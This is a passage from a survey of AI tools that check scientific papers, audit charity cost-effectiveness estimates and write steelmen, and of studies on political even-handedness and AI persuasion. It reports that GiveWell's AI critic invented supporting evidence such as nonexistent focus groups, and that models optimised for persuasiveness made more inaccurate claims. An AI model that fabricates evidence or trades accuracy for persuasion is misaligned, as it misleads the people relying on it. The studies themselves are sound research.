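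Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. In May 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a test built from real errors. The researchers collected papers that their authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv, and others that readers had criticised on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. They kept an error only if a reader could identify it from the paper alone and the paper's authors had admitted it. This left 91 errors in 83 papers, including 37 faulty equations or proofs, 27 duplicated images and 18 inconsistencies in data. The papers' authors had issued corrections for 59 of the errors and retractions for the other 32.

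The researchers gave each paper to ten models and asked for a list of errors and their locations. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1% of the errors, and no other model found more than 6%. When an error counted as found if any of four runs caught it, o3's recall rose to 37.8%. But the models rarely found the same errors from one run to the next, so agreement between runs did little to show whether a reported error was correct.

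The precision figures are slightly too low, because SPOT counts any flagged error that is not on its list as wrong, even if it is real. The effect is probably small, since experts who examined the flags on a few papers found only one real error missing from the list, a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres. Many of the other flags were simple misunderstandings. In a chemistry paper, o3 reported a contradiction between two concentrations of an acid, but one was measured before mixing and the other after. In a mathematics paper with a gap that invalidated most of its results, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fault only with the one section that the gap did not affect.

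SPOT also gives some evidence that training models to reason helped them find errors. Given only the text, R1 found 14.8% of the 48 errors that a reader could detect without figures. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base, found 1.9%. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same on the full test with or without a long reasoning trace.

Another study from the same month looks far more encouraging. In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) tested five models on 245 papers withdrawn from arXiv, about half of them in mathematics. Each model could list up to five problems per paper, and it scored a hit if two language models used as judges agreed that one of those problems matched the authors' reason for withdrawing. o3 scored a hit on 64.9% of the papers when given PDFs and 71.0% when given the LaTeX, for 32 to 38 cents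 per paper. A smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, reached about 60% for 4 cents per paper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 16.3% with PDFs and reported no problems in most of them.

o3 found 21% of the errors in SPOT but scored a hit on 71% of the withdrawn papers, partly because of images. More than a quarter of SPOT's errors were duplicated images, and o3 found none of those in four runs. But on the 48 errors that did not depend on figures, its recall was still only 26% to 35%, so the scoring probably matters too. SPOT required the right location as well as a matching description. For the withdrawn papers, the authors' explanations were sometimes vague, such as a crucial error in a certain lemma, which makes a match easier. o3 was also one of the two judges, so it helped grade its own answers.

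The withdrawn-papers study did not measure precision, so a model could list five problems for every paper without lowering its score, and o3 listed 4.8 on average. The 71% result shows that o3 could often find an error when there was one, but every paper in the study was known to be faulty, so it did not test what o3 would do with a sound paper. In the SPOT test, o3 produced about 15 wrong flags for every correct one.

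### Mistakes in published AI papers

By the end of 2025, precision was much better, at least for errors with a clear right answer. Bianchi and colleagues built their checker on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from three leading venues for AI research, for less than 50 cents per paper. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers and an average of 4.7 per paper. The researchers checked all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%.

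Much of the gain over SPOT comes from a broader definition of error. SPOT counted only errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction, but this study also counted wrong cross-references and typos in formulas. When nearly every paper contains small mistakes, p in the formula above is close to 1 and high precision is much easier to achieve. The researchers considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive, meaning they could change a result or mislead a reader. That is 27% of all the flags, and the 60 papers were ones in which the checker had already reported something substantive. A reader who only wants to know about serious problems would still have to discard most of the flags.

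Some of the problems were serious. In a paper on graph neural networks, the checker found an invalid step in the proof of a theorem, and a human reviewer then constructed a counterexample showing the theorem itself was false. In another paper, a single mistake in probability theory invalidated three of the four main theoretical results.

To measure recall, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them. It did best on mathematics and formulas, at 66.7%, and less well on errors in the text (55.9%) and in cross-references (53.8%). With only 90 errors split among four categories, these differences could easily be due to chance. The overall figure suggests that when the checker found no errors, this was weak evidence that the paper was correct.

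The checker also proposed corrections for 207 of the confirmed mistakes. Reviewers judged 157 of these corrections adequate, which suggests that finding a mistake is easier than correcting it.

### Giving the flags to authors

A false alarm does less harm if it goes to someone who can quickly dismiss it. In November 2025, Google offered its Gemini-backed feedback tool to authors about to submit papers to STOC 2026, a leading conference on the theory of computing. Participation was optional, and the programme committee would not see the reviews (Woodruff, *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC*). Authors opted in for more than 80% of the papers submitted by the end of the experiment (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025, *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*). One author reported that the tool had found an "embarrassingly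 simple bug that evaded us for months", which made the paper's proof entirely incorrect.

Google then ran the same kind of experiment at ICML, a large machine learning conference, in January 2026. Jayaram and colleagues report surveys of 124 STOC authors and 733 ICML authors:

| | STOC | ICML |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Found the feedback mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
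| Learned of a theoretical error that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments as a result | not reported | 31% |

Authors may mind false alarms much less than other readers do, which would reconcile the results. Almost all of the STOC respondents wanted to use the tool again, although over 40% did not find its feedback mostly factual. They knew their own proofs, so they could discard a bad objection in minutes, and a good one might save them from publishing a false theorem. Jayaram and colleagues point out that reviewers rarely check STOC proofs in full, so many of these errors would probably have gone unnoticed.

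The surveys are limited because authors who liked the tool may have been more likely to reply, and no author could report an error that the tool had missed. Jayaram and colleagues also note that removing a weak paper's obvious mistakes may make it look better than it is and give reviewers more work. ICLR, another machine learning conference, has since made the tool available to its authors.

To measure recall, the Google team used the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them, and the full tool, running on the same model, found 89.7%. In a paper on Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim, while the full tool constructed a counterexample that broke the main theorem. These figures are not directly comparable with o3's 21.1%, which covered every kind of error and was scored more strictly.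 The papers had also been online for longer, so a 2026 model may have seen their withdrawal notices in training. But both Gemini results used the same papers and grading, so the gain from dividing up the work is probably real. Jayaram and colleagues do not report the tool's precision on this test.

### Checking the older literature

*AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (Nature, August 2026) reported that AI agents were good at finding faults in decades-old papers and reference databases. Such faults can matter more than those in a new manuscript, because other researchers may have relied on the faulty work for years.

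Alonso Castillo-Ramirez of the University of Guadalajara writes that mathematicians often know of errors in old papers that nobody has publicly corrected. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five were real. One was in a 2023 paper that Castillo-Ramirez had co-written, in a section with a subtle calculation that had long seemed doubtful. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the proof of a theorem in that section misdescribed some of the functions involved. Five flags are too few to estimate precision reliably, and nobody knows how many errors the AI missed in the other papers. Still, five correct flags in a row from o3 would have been astonishing in the spring of 2025.

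Many economics journals publish the data and code behind their articles, so an agent can run the code and compare the output with the printed numbers. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) did this for 4,452 articles in five journals and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. A discrepancy may be tiny or have no effect on an article's conclusions, so 78% is not an estimate of the share of articles that are wrong. The method could also uncover mistakes that can't be detected from the article alone, such as a table that doesn't match the code's output.

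### Errors that need judgement

A careful reader can find some errors from the paper alone, such as a wrong multiplication, two inconsistent tables or a broken proof. Other errors require outside knowledge or judgement. For example, a reader cannot tell whether a control group was a fair comparison without knowing what else might have differed between the groups. Deciding whether a conclusion is inflated requires judging how much the evidence can support.

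The early tests provide little evidence about errors of this second kind, because the researchers mostly left them out to have a clear ground truth. Only two of SPOT's 91 errors concerned experimental setup. Zhang and Abernethy excluded papers whose problem lay in unreliable data or in work they cited. Bianchi and colleagues told their checker not to comment on experimental design.

A checker can sometimes find errors that require knowledge from outside the paper. One AI paper gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs, and Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged the figure, putting the real number at about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so its model must have learned the number in training. Judging the importance of mistakes was harder. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker classified 76 as substantive and the human reviewers classified 86, but only 62 were in both groups.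 The reviewers also disagreed among themselves, so there was no firm standard for judging the checker's classifications.

Recent models are very good at finding methodological errors that researchers can define in advance. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) classifies errors in policy evaluations, which are studies of the effects of a tax, subsidy or law, and tests how well 80 model configurations find them. The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models found five out of six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. Over the past year, the lowest price for finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold. In a Russian-language article for the science magazine *N + 1*, Slava Gomenyuk (2026) reports that language models also found methodological errors in clinical studies better than people did, and that Anthropic's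 Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99%.

The 99% recall for policy evaluations comes from papers with one error each. Recall falls when a paper contains several errors, as most published papers probably do. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also found that the models' stated confidence was too unreliable for deciding which flags a person could safely skip. So the human checking that Newman's volunteers struggled to organise is still necessary, even though the models now miss far fewer errors.

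In November 2026, a widely shared post on X announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had helped find 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examined the claim. The project had screened about 50,000 papers, but mostly for signs of plagiarism, retraction or machine-written text, and had found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers, starting with 200 of the most cited. Durrett, a computer scientist, concludes that many of the supposed errors were the AI's own mistakes, which experts could spot quickly.

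The first item on the list concerned a 2015 paper on how the chemical make-up of galaxies changes over time. The paper said that its simulations matched observations, and the AI objected that the match depended on how the paper combined different calibrations of the measurements. Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, thought the paper's wording was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence. The AI's proposed correction also gave too much weight to one calibration that specialists generally avoid. Torrey had no obvious reason to protect the paper, since he had co-written one of the studies that criticise its claim.

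Torrey looked at only a few of the 872 items, so we can't calculate the list's precision from this. The same model had scored 99% on clinical studies, but the two results are compatible because a high score on known errors shows only that a model rarely misses them. The model could still often report debatable choices as major errors, and in this case only someone who knew the field could tell the difference.

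## Auditing essays and quantitative analyses

An auditor can separate the checkable errors in an essay or policy analysis from its debatable assumptions by running several narrow checks, each with its own method, instead of asking a model for a general opinion. *Announcing RoastMyPost* (Gooen, 2025) describes a tool that works this way. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a non-profit that builds forecasting and estimation tools, released it in December 2025.

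### How RoastMyPost divides the work

A user pastes in a text or gives the address of a public post, chooses which evaluators to run, and waits one to five minutes. The software cuts the text into chunks, and most evaluators examine each chunk separately. Nearly all the language-model work uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are the main narrow checks:

| Check | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
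| Facts | Looks up a claim with Perplexity, an AI search service, then judges it | Sees little context, and cost limits the number of claims per post |
| Fallacies | Compares the text with a list of error types, then filters the results | Too critical, and does no web searches |
| Arithmetic | Recalculates with ordinary software, or asks a language model if that fails | Handles mostly simple sums |
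| Links | Asks each website whether the page exists | Many websites block such requests |
| Forecasts | Turns a stated probability into an explicit question and compares it with an AI forecast | Covers only yes-or-no forecasts given as percentages |

These checks differ in how much they can establish. Recalculation can show that a sum is wrong. A working link shows that a page exists, but not that it supports the claim. The forecast check can show only that an AI forecaster disagrees with the author, who may be right.

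Small steps are cheap to run and easy to test, but an evaluator that is given only one chunk can't tell whether the author defends a claim later in the post. The fallacy check therefore ends with a step in which a model receives the whole post and all the comments, removes some of the comments and writes a summary. RoastMyPost also offers broader reviewers, such as the EA Epistemic Auditor, which reads the whole post in a single prompt and returns a score and at most five comments.

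Gooen says the tool has a significant rate of false alarms. It suits people looking for possible problems to investigate, but Gooen does not consider it reliable enough for public verdicts or for deciding what to publish.

The first users mostly agreed. Aidan Kankyoku, commenting under the announcement, wrote that the tool had flagged a sentence in his introduction as an unsupported generalisation, although most of the post supported it. The tool also flagged a view that Kankyoku had described only to criticise. Its fact check put the number of farmed chickens above the number of farmed shrimps, possibly by confusing the number killed with the number alive at one time. Kankyoku thought almost none of the tool's comments called for an edit. David Reinstein, who runs evaluations of research, was more positive and found the tool useful for both posts and research, though its many overlapping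 outputs could be overwhelming.

Missing context can't explain all the bad comments, because the broad reviewers made similar mistakes. In February 2026, Anthony DiGiovanni described trying two of them on drafts of philosophical blog posts. They objected to hedging and to passages meant to prevent misreadings, and they listed "hidden assumptions" that the drafts discussed openly. When a draft argued that some claim lacked empirical support, a reviewer complained that this argument lacked empirical support. DiGiovanni still found the reviewers somewhat useful for showing how readers might misunderstand a draft.

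### GiveWell's trial

GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) reports a more systematic trial. GiveWell researches charitable programmes and directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to those it considers most cost-effective. Red teaming means attacking work to find its weaknesses. From May to September 2025, GiveWell tried using AI to red team its research on six kinds of programme: water chlorination, malnutrition treatment, syphilis screening, malaria vaccines, preventive malaria medicine and bed nets.

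ChatGPT 5 Pro searched the academic literature and wrote a summary of 15 to 20 pages. A model then received this summary along with GiveWell's report and internal documents. It had to list 20 to 30 possible criticisms, check whether the report already covered each one, estimate each one's effect on cost-effectiveness and keep the best 15. GiveWell's researchers then decided which of these deserved more work. The process took about 75 minutes of staff time per programme, including an hour spent reading the output.

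About 85% of the criticisms either seemed unlikely to affect GiveWell's conclusions or misunderstood its work. By December 2025, GiveWell had the informal impression that newer models had raised the share of useful criticisms from 15% to around 30%, but it had not repeated the test.

The researchers listed 17 issues worth pursuing across the six programmes, 11 of which they had already thought of. Those 11 are still some evidence of the models' ability, since GiveWell says they appeared neither in the documents the models received nor in its public writing on the topics. One of the six new issues concerned malnutrition treatment. Clinics weigh children on arrival, when they are at their worst, and again when they leave. Weight varies from day to day, so some children would weigh more the second time even without treatment. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimate of the weight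 gain, although the estimate also leaves out other benefits of the programme.

The AI often invented details, sometimes to support a reasonable point. It argued that free chlorine dispensers might make local officials less willing to invest in piped water, which GiveWell thought plausible, but it cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that do not seem to exist. It also criticised data that GiveWell does not use, and predicted "15-25%" falls in cost-effectiveness without a solid basis, perhaps because it could not work with GiveWell's large spreadsheets.

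Asking the AI to filter its own results did not help, but researchers sometimes got more useful answers by asking follow-up questions and challenging weak arguments. The AI was most useful on topics GiveWell had read least about. It found studies on syphilis that were new to the researchers, but it rarely raised anything they had not considered about bed nets, which they knew thoroughly.

### Whether more elaborate systems do better

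An outside developer blamed GiveWell's method, which gave one model everything at once. *GiveWell’s AI red-teaming limitations aren’t a model problem* describes how the developer divided the water chlorination research among several agents. Some investigated narrow questions, one checked every citation, and one ran calculations on GiveWell's spreadsheet. Other agents then argued over the surviving criticisms. The system cost about $30 to run, and 28 of its 31 criticisms passed.

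That 90% is not comparable with GiveWell's 15%, because AI agents decided which criticisms passed, and the developer acknowledges that the agents may have been too lenient. The system also used a different company's model, so dividing the work among agents may not explain the improvement. GiveWell replied that it had since built a multi-agent system that did better than its first method.

*Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (Havranek and Irsova, 2026) compares three AI reports on each of 44 meta-analyses in economics (studies that pool the results of earlier studies). Each paper's authors ranked the reports by how much they would help improve the paper. One report came from a single pass by a leading model, and the other two came from two systems of debating agents, which Havranek and Irsova had built and expected to win. The papers' authors preferred the single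 pass, placing it on average 0.66 ranks above one system and 0.57 above the other, which had used about thirty times as much text as the single pass.

A tool built for one kind of document may do better. *Off-the-Shelf LLM, Human Expert, or Purpose-Built Agent* (2026) compared ways of checking health economic models, the spreadsheets that agencies use to judge whether a treatment is worth its price. An ordinary language model had a precision of only 31%, while a specialised agent reached 85%. The agent also beat human experts, but they were working under time pressure, and the best results came from pairing it with a senior expert. Whether a spreadsheet formula is wrong does not depend on the reader's opinion. The economists were judging how useful advice on a finished paper was, which is less definite and may be why the more elaborate tool helped them so little.

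GiveWell's later experience fits this explanation. In August 2026, GiveWell said that an AI model with human oversight could now catch errors in its cost-effectiveness calculations that staff previously needed tedious reviews to find. It reported "more limited success" in using AI to criticise its research more broadly.

### Auditing a small estimate

Suppose that a charity wants to give out water filters for a year and sends a funder this estimate:

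> The programme costs $120,000 and reaches 10,000 people, which is $12 per person. In a trial, filters prevented 4 days of illness per person per year. The evidence is weak, so we discount the effect by 50%, to 2 days. The programme therefore costs $12 / 2 = $6 per day of illness prevented.

The funder pays for programmes that cost less than $10 per day of illness prevented, so this one qualifies.

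An arithmetic check would miss the mistakes, because they are in the inputs. According to the charity's list of villages, the 10,000 people are 8,000 residents and 2,000 schoolchildren. But the schoolchildren live in the villages and are already among the 8,000, so the charity has counted them twice. The true cost is $120,000 / 8,000 = $15 per person. There is also a unit error. According to the trial report, the filters prevented 4 days of illness over two years, so the effect is 2 days a year, or 1 day after the discount. The programme therefore costs $15 / 1 = $15 per day of illness prevented and no longer qualifies.

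A checker can establish both mistakes if it has the village list and the trial report. It could only guess from the estimate alone, because 10,000 people and 4 days are believable figures. *Can a Large Language Model Quality Control a Health Economic Model* (2026) reports the same problem. A general-purpose language model found most of the errors that researchers had planted in health economic models, but the 14 it missed were all in cells with valid formulas and believable results. The study suggests that the model would miss fewer errors if it were given the source documents.

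Suppose the checker also objects that 50% is too harsh a discount and proposes 20%. The effect becomes 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 days, the cost per day falls to $15 / 1.6 = $9.38, and the programme qualifies again. A second reviewer who distrusts the trial might propose 75%, which raises the cost per day to $30. Both proposals substitute the reviewer's judgement for the charity's. Neither corrects a mistake, even if it is argued fluently.

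A checker can still find out whether the funder has discounted similar evidence differently, or how much the effects found in small trials usually shrink in larger ones. It can also calculate the discount at which the decision changes. The programme costs exactly $10 per day when the discount is 25%, because $15 / (2 × 0.75) = $10, so the decision depends on whether the discount should be more or less than 25%.

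The checker should also find out what the discount already covers. If the charity chose 50% partly because people in the trial reported their own illnesses, a critic who wants a further cut for self-reporting is counting the same weakness twice.

### Ranking criticisms by their effect on the conclusion

The checker might also notice that the budget leaves out $600 for training staff. This criticism would be correct and sound careful, but including the $600 would only raise the original estimate from $6.00 to $6.03. Criticisms like this are the main burden an AI audit places on its reader. A reader can reject obvious nonsense in seconds, but has to look something up to judge a plausible criticism, and often learns that it is true but makes no difference. GiveWell's researchers spent about an hour on each set of 15 or so criticisms. If each took equally long, some 50 minutes went to criticisms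 that weren't useful.

A ranking would let the reader start with the criticisms that could change the decision and stop when the rest no longer matter. For the filters, it might look like this:

| Criticism | Cost per day if this were the only change | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The trial result covers two years | $12.00 | The trial report |
| The discount should be 75% | $12.00 | Judgement |
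| The discount should be 20% | $3.75 | Judgement |
| The estimate counts schoolchildren twice | $7.50 | The village list |
| The budget omits training | $6.03 | The budget |

Only the first two would take the programme over the $10 limit on their own, but criticisms can also matter in combination. Suppose the funder corrects the trial result and settles on a 30% discount. The programme then costs $8.57 per day with the double count and $10.71 without it, so correcting an error that seemed harmless now takes the programme over the limit. The charity should therefore correct every established error, however small, and use the ranking to decide which other criticisms deserve someone's time.

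GiveWell has directly measured how criticism affected its decisions, though for an earlier exercise in which people did the red teaming. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* estimates that the problems they found in 2023 led to about $37 million in grants that GiveWell would not otherwise have made, and prevented about $20 million in others, out of roughly $340 million in 2024. The biggest change came from using several sources of data on disease instead of one, which a count of the problems found would not have shown.

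AI reviewers can make significant criticisms. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, mostly from *Nature Communications*. The scientists judged 86% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, against 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper, but GPT-5.2's correct criticisms were more significant on average. One possible reason is that the AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms per paper, which forced them to leave out their weakest points, while the human reviewers had no limit.

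Criticisms are hard to rank by significance. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time but on its significance only 60% of the time. In a spreadsheet, software can measure a criticism's effect by changing the disputed number and recalculating, which is safer than relying on the AI's estimate. An essay has no number to change, so the nearest equivalent is to ask whether the conclusion would still follow if the criticism were right, which itself requires judging the argument.

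*Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) partly avoids the problem by also counting how many AI reviewers raised a point. On 20 computer architecture papers, an author who read only the top dozen groups of comments would find most of the human reviewers' concerns that the AI had caught. But agreement between AI reviewers is weaker evidence than it looks, because their judgments tend to be correlated. Kim and colleagues found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

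Using an AI judge to rank the reports carries a similar risk. Havranek and Irsova asked Gemini, whose model family had written none of the reports, to rank them in place of the papers' authors. Gemini ranked one of the debating systems first, whereas the authors had preferred the single pass. Authors who remembered their journal's referee report usually ranked it first and never last, but in a separate exercise three AI judges almost always ranked the real referee report last.

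## Writing the strongest case for a position

Someone writing a steelman looks for many of the same faults in an argument as an auditor would, but then tries to repair them without turning it into a different argument. Steelmanning is most useful on contested questions, because people who have seen only a weak version of the other side's argument don't know whether they could answer a strong one.

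### Repairing an argument

Suppose that a town plans to close its main shopping street to cars, and a shopkeeper objects:

> Closing the street will kill the shops. My cousin's shop in another town went bust after they did it.

A supporter of the closure who wants to steelman this objection could go through five steps:

1. Identify the thesis. The shopkeeper opposes this closure and is not defending traffic in general, so the steelman need not claim that exhaust fumes are harmless.
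2. Supply the missing premises. The argument assumes that many customers drive, that they would go elsewhere if they couldn't park nearby, and that losing the shops would cost the town more than a quieter street is worth. The position's best defenders would accept all of this. They would probably reject the premise that trade always matters more than health, which would also support the conclusion but is much easier to attack.
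3. Replace weak evidence with strong. One bankruptcy shows very little. Suppose the writer finds that takings in three similar towns fell by about a tenth in the first year and recovered by the third. Most shops on this street would lose money after such a fall, and their savings would last only a few months.
4. Answer the main objection. Supporters of the closure will point to the recovery. But a shop that closes in the first year can't benefit from a recovery in the third.
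5. Keep the result recognisable. The new evidence would also suit a compromise, in which the council closes the street and compensates the shops. The shopkeeper may not want that, so the writer should leave it out and ask some shopkeepers whether the draft says what they mean.

The result might read:

> The council should not go ahead with this plan. In similar towns, takings fell by about a tenth in the first year. They recovered by the third, but most of our shops could not survive that long. A quieter street would be good, but keeping the shops matters more.

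The new version is much harder to dismiss than the original. Its claim is narrower because the evidence doesn't show that every closure puts the shops out of business.

A language model can easily go wrong at the third step, because it can invent evidence as fluently as it reports real evidence. GiveWell ran into this problem with its AI critic.

### Asking the people who hold the view

In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test of the fifth step, the ideological Turing test. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In Caplan's version, an outsider writes a statement of a view, and people who hold the view try to tell it from statements by their own side. The outsider passes if they do no better than chance, as when twenty shopkeepers each read one real statement and one imitation, and only about ten pick out the imitation.

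Passing the test shows that the outsider understands how holders of the view talk, which is different from arguing well. The remark about the cousin would pass easily, since a shopkeeper made it. The improved version might fail because it is better informed than what most shopkeepers say. An AI's prose style could also reveal that it wrote the statement, even if the content is accurate. A tester could partly avoid these problems by asking the shopkeepers which statement they would rather have represent them.

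Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) names the ideological Turing test as a goal for the company's models, which should describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support. Anthropic's evaluation, however, used a method that is easier to automate.

### Asking a model for both sides

The paired-prompt method gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing perspectives, such as a request for an essay in favor of closing a street and another for an essay against it. A grader then compares the answers. If one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets a few bullet points, the pair scores low on even-handedness.

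In November 2025, Anthropic tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides of 150 topics, mostly in American politics. The tasks included writing arguments, persuasive essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

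The order of the top four means little, and even GPT-5's lower score is hard to interpret because Anthropic gave its own models standing instructions to be even-handed but gave GPT-5 and Gemini none. Using Claude as the grader seems to have mattered less. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same answers, it agreed with Claude about even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. But the two models could agree because they make the same mistakes.

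Anthropic also measured how often answers acknowledged the opposing view. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. It is unclear how often a good steelman should do this, since it has to answer the main objection but gets weaker if it keeps conceding points.

Scores have since risen. In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In October, Anthropic reported 99% for three newer models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, could not find how many pairs or which grader Anthropic had used. It tried 36 pairs of its own on two of the models, and graders from other companies passed between 34 and 36 of them. That sample is too small to rule out a true rate well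 below 99%, but the results suggest that the test has become too easy to separate the best models.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five wordings per topic that range from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, grades each answer from 0 (best) to 1, checking whether it dismisses the user's view, amplifies it, offers political opinions as the model's own, covers only one side, or refuses without good reason.

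The two versions of GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models. Neutral and mildly slanted questions caused little bias. Emotionally charged questions caused a moderate amount, and liberal ones had the stronger effect. OpenAI doesn't count one-sided coverage as a fault if the user asked for it, so its test measures how fairly a model answers a question and gives little evidence of how well it argues a case on request.

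Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's results show that reasoning models are better at steelmanning, even though a long trace leaves room to look for missing premises and try out replies. In OpenAI's test, o3, a reasoning model, did slightly worse than GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, with a worst-case score of 0.138 against 0.107 (higher is worse), but the two models differ in many other ways. Anthropic made a cleaner comparison by running its own models with and without extended thinking, and found no significant improvement. Both companies were measuring fairness, though, and reasoning at length might improve the cases for both sides without making them any more equal.

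### What a balanced pair can hide

If a model writes three vague paragraphs for closing the street and three equally vague paragraphs against it, the pair is even-handed but doesn't help either side. Graders can miss worse problems than vagueness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

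Equal treatment can also be the wrong target. If nine good studies support one side and one poor study supports the other, an honest case for the first side will have stronger evidence. A model could score better on equal treatment by leaving out some of the good studies or overstating the poor one.

People may also see a slant where an AI grader detects none. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in models' answers on contentious topics. The study is older than most of the models Anthropic tested, so models may have improved since then. The grader may also share the models' slant and therefore miss it.

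Tests with single prompts also leave out what a chatbot remembers about its user. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans put the same questions to their own ChatGPT accounts just before the November midterm elections, with memory switched on and off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. The shift is small and the results are preliminary, but users would struggle to notice it because it seems to come from what the answers emphasised. ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

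### The same skill in the service of one side

The main objection to building systems that are good at steelmanning is that a campaign could send voters the strongest case for its own position without the case for the opposing one. There is now a lot of evidence about how well such a campaign might work.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk with language models meant to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

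The researchers gave the models different strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Regardless of strategy, the best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims a model made.

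Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Overall, a fact-checking model rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the facts-and-evidence strategy, only 62% of its claims were accurate, against 78% with other strategies. The researchers saw the same pattern when they compared models or trained them differently:

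| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model picks the most persuasive of several replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o replaces the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| The model trains on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| The model receives an instruction to make up facts | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

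The reward model in the first row had learned to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, the kind of target Finnveden warned about in 2024.

The last row is more encouraging, because making things up on purpose did not help. After allowing for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that false claims gave a model an extra advantage. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims so quickly. If so, a writer who checked every claim and dropped the false ones would lose some persuasive force, but only because the case would contain fewer claims.

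*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people, including 56 elite debaters who had researched the issues and could win up to £1,000. The models moved listeners 4.6 points further than the debaters did. When the researchers held a model to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Listeners were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

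A written steelman is less worrying than a persuasive conversation, because it can't respond to its reader. In the 2025 study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. But the message still shifted people's views by about 7 points, and a fully accurate case can mislead by what it leaves out.

### Showing both cases together

Proponents reply that a reader who sees the strongest case for each side is in a different position from a voter who sees only one. This is plausible, because an opposing case can supply the missing evidence that Ought's judges tended to overlook. Debates between AI advocates on factual claims depend on the same idea.

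The evidence for the reply is mostly indirect. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people argued about politics with an AI partner. Those who argued for their own side showed an immediate rise in empathy towards their opponents, which the researchers think may come from reading counterarguments over several rounds. But the effects depended on which side people argued, and the experiment was too small to show whether having an AI partner helped. A rise in empathy also doesn't show that people's opinions became better founded.

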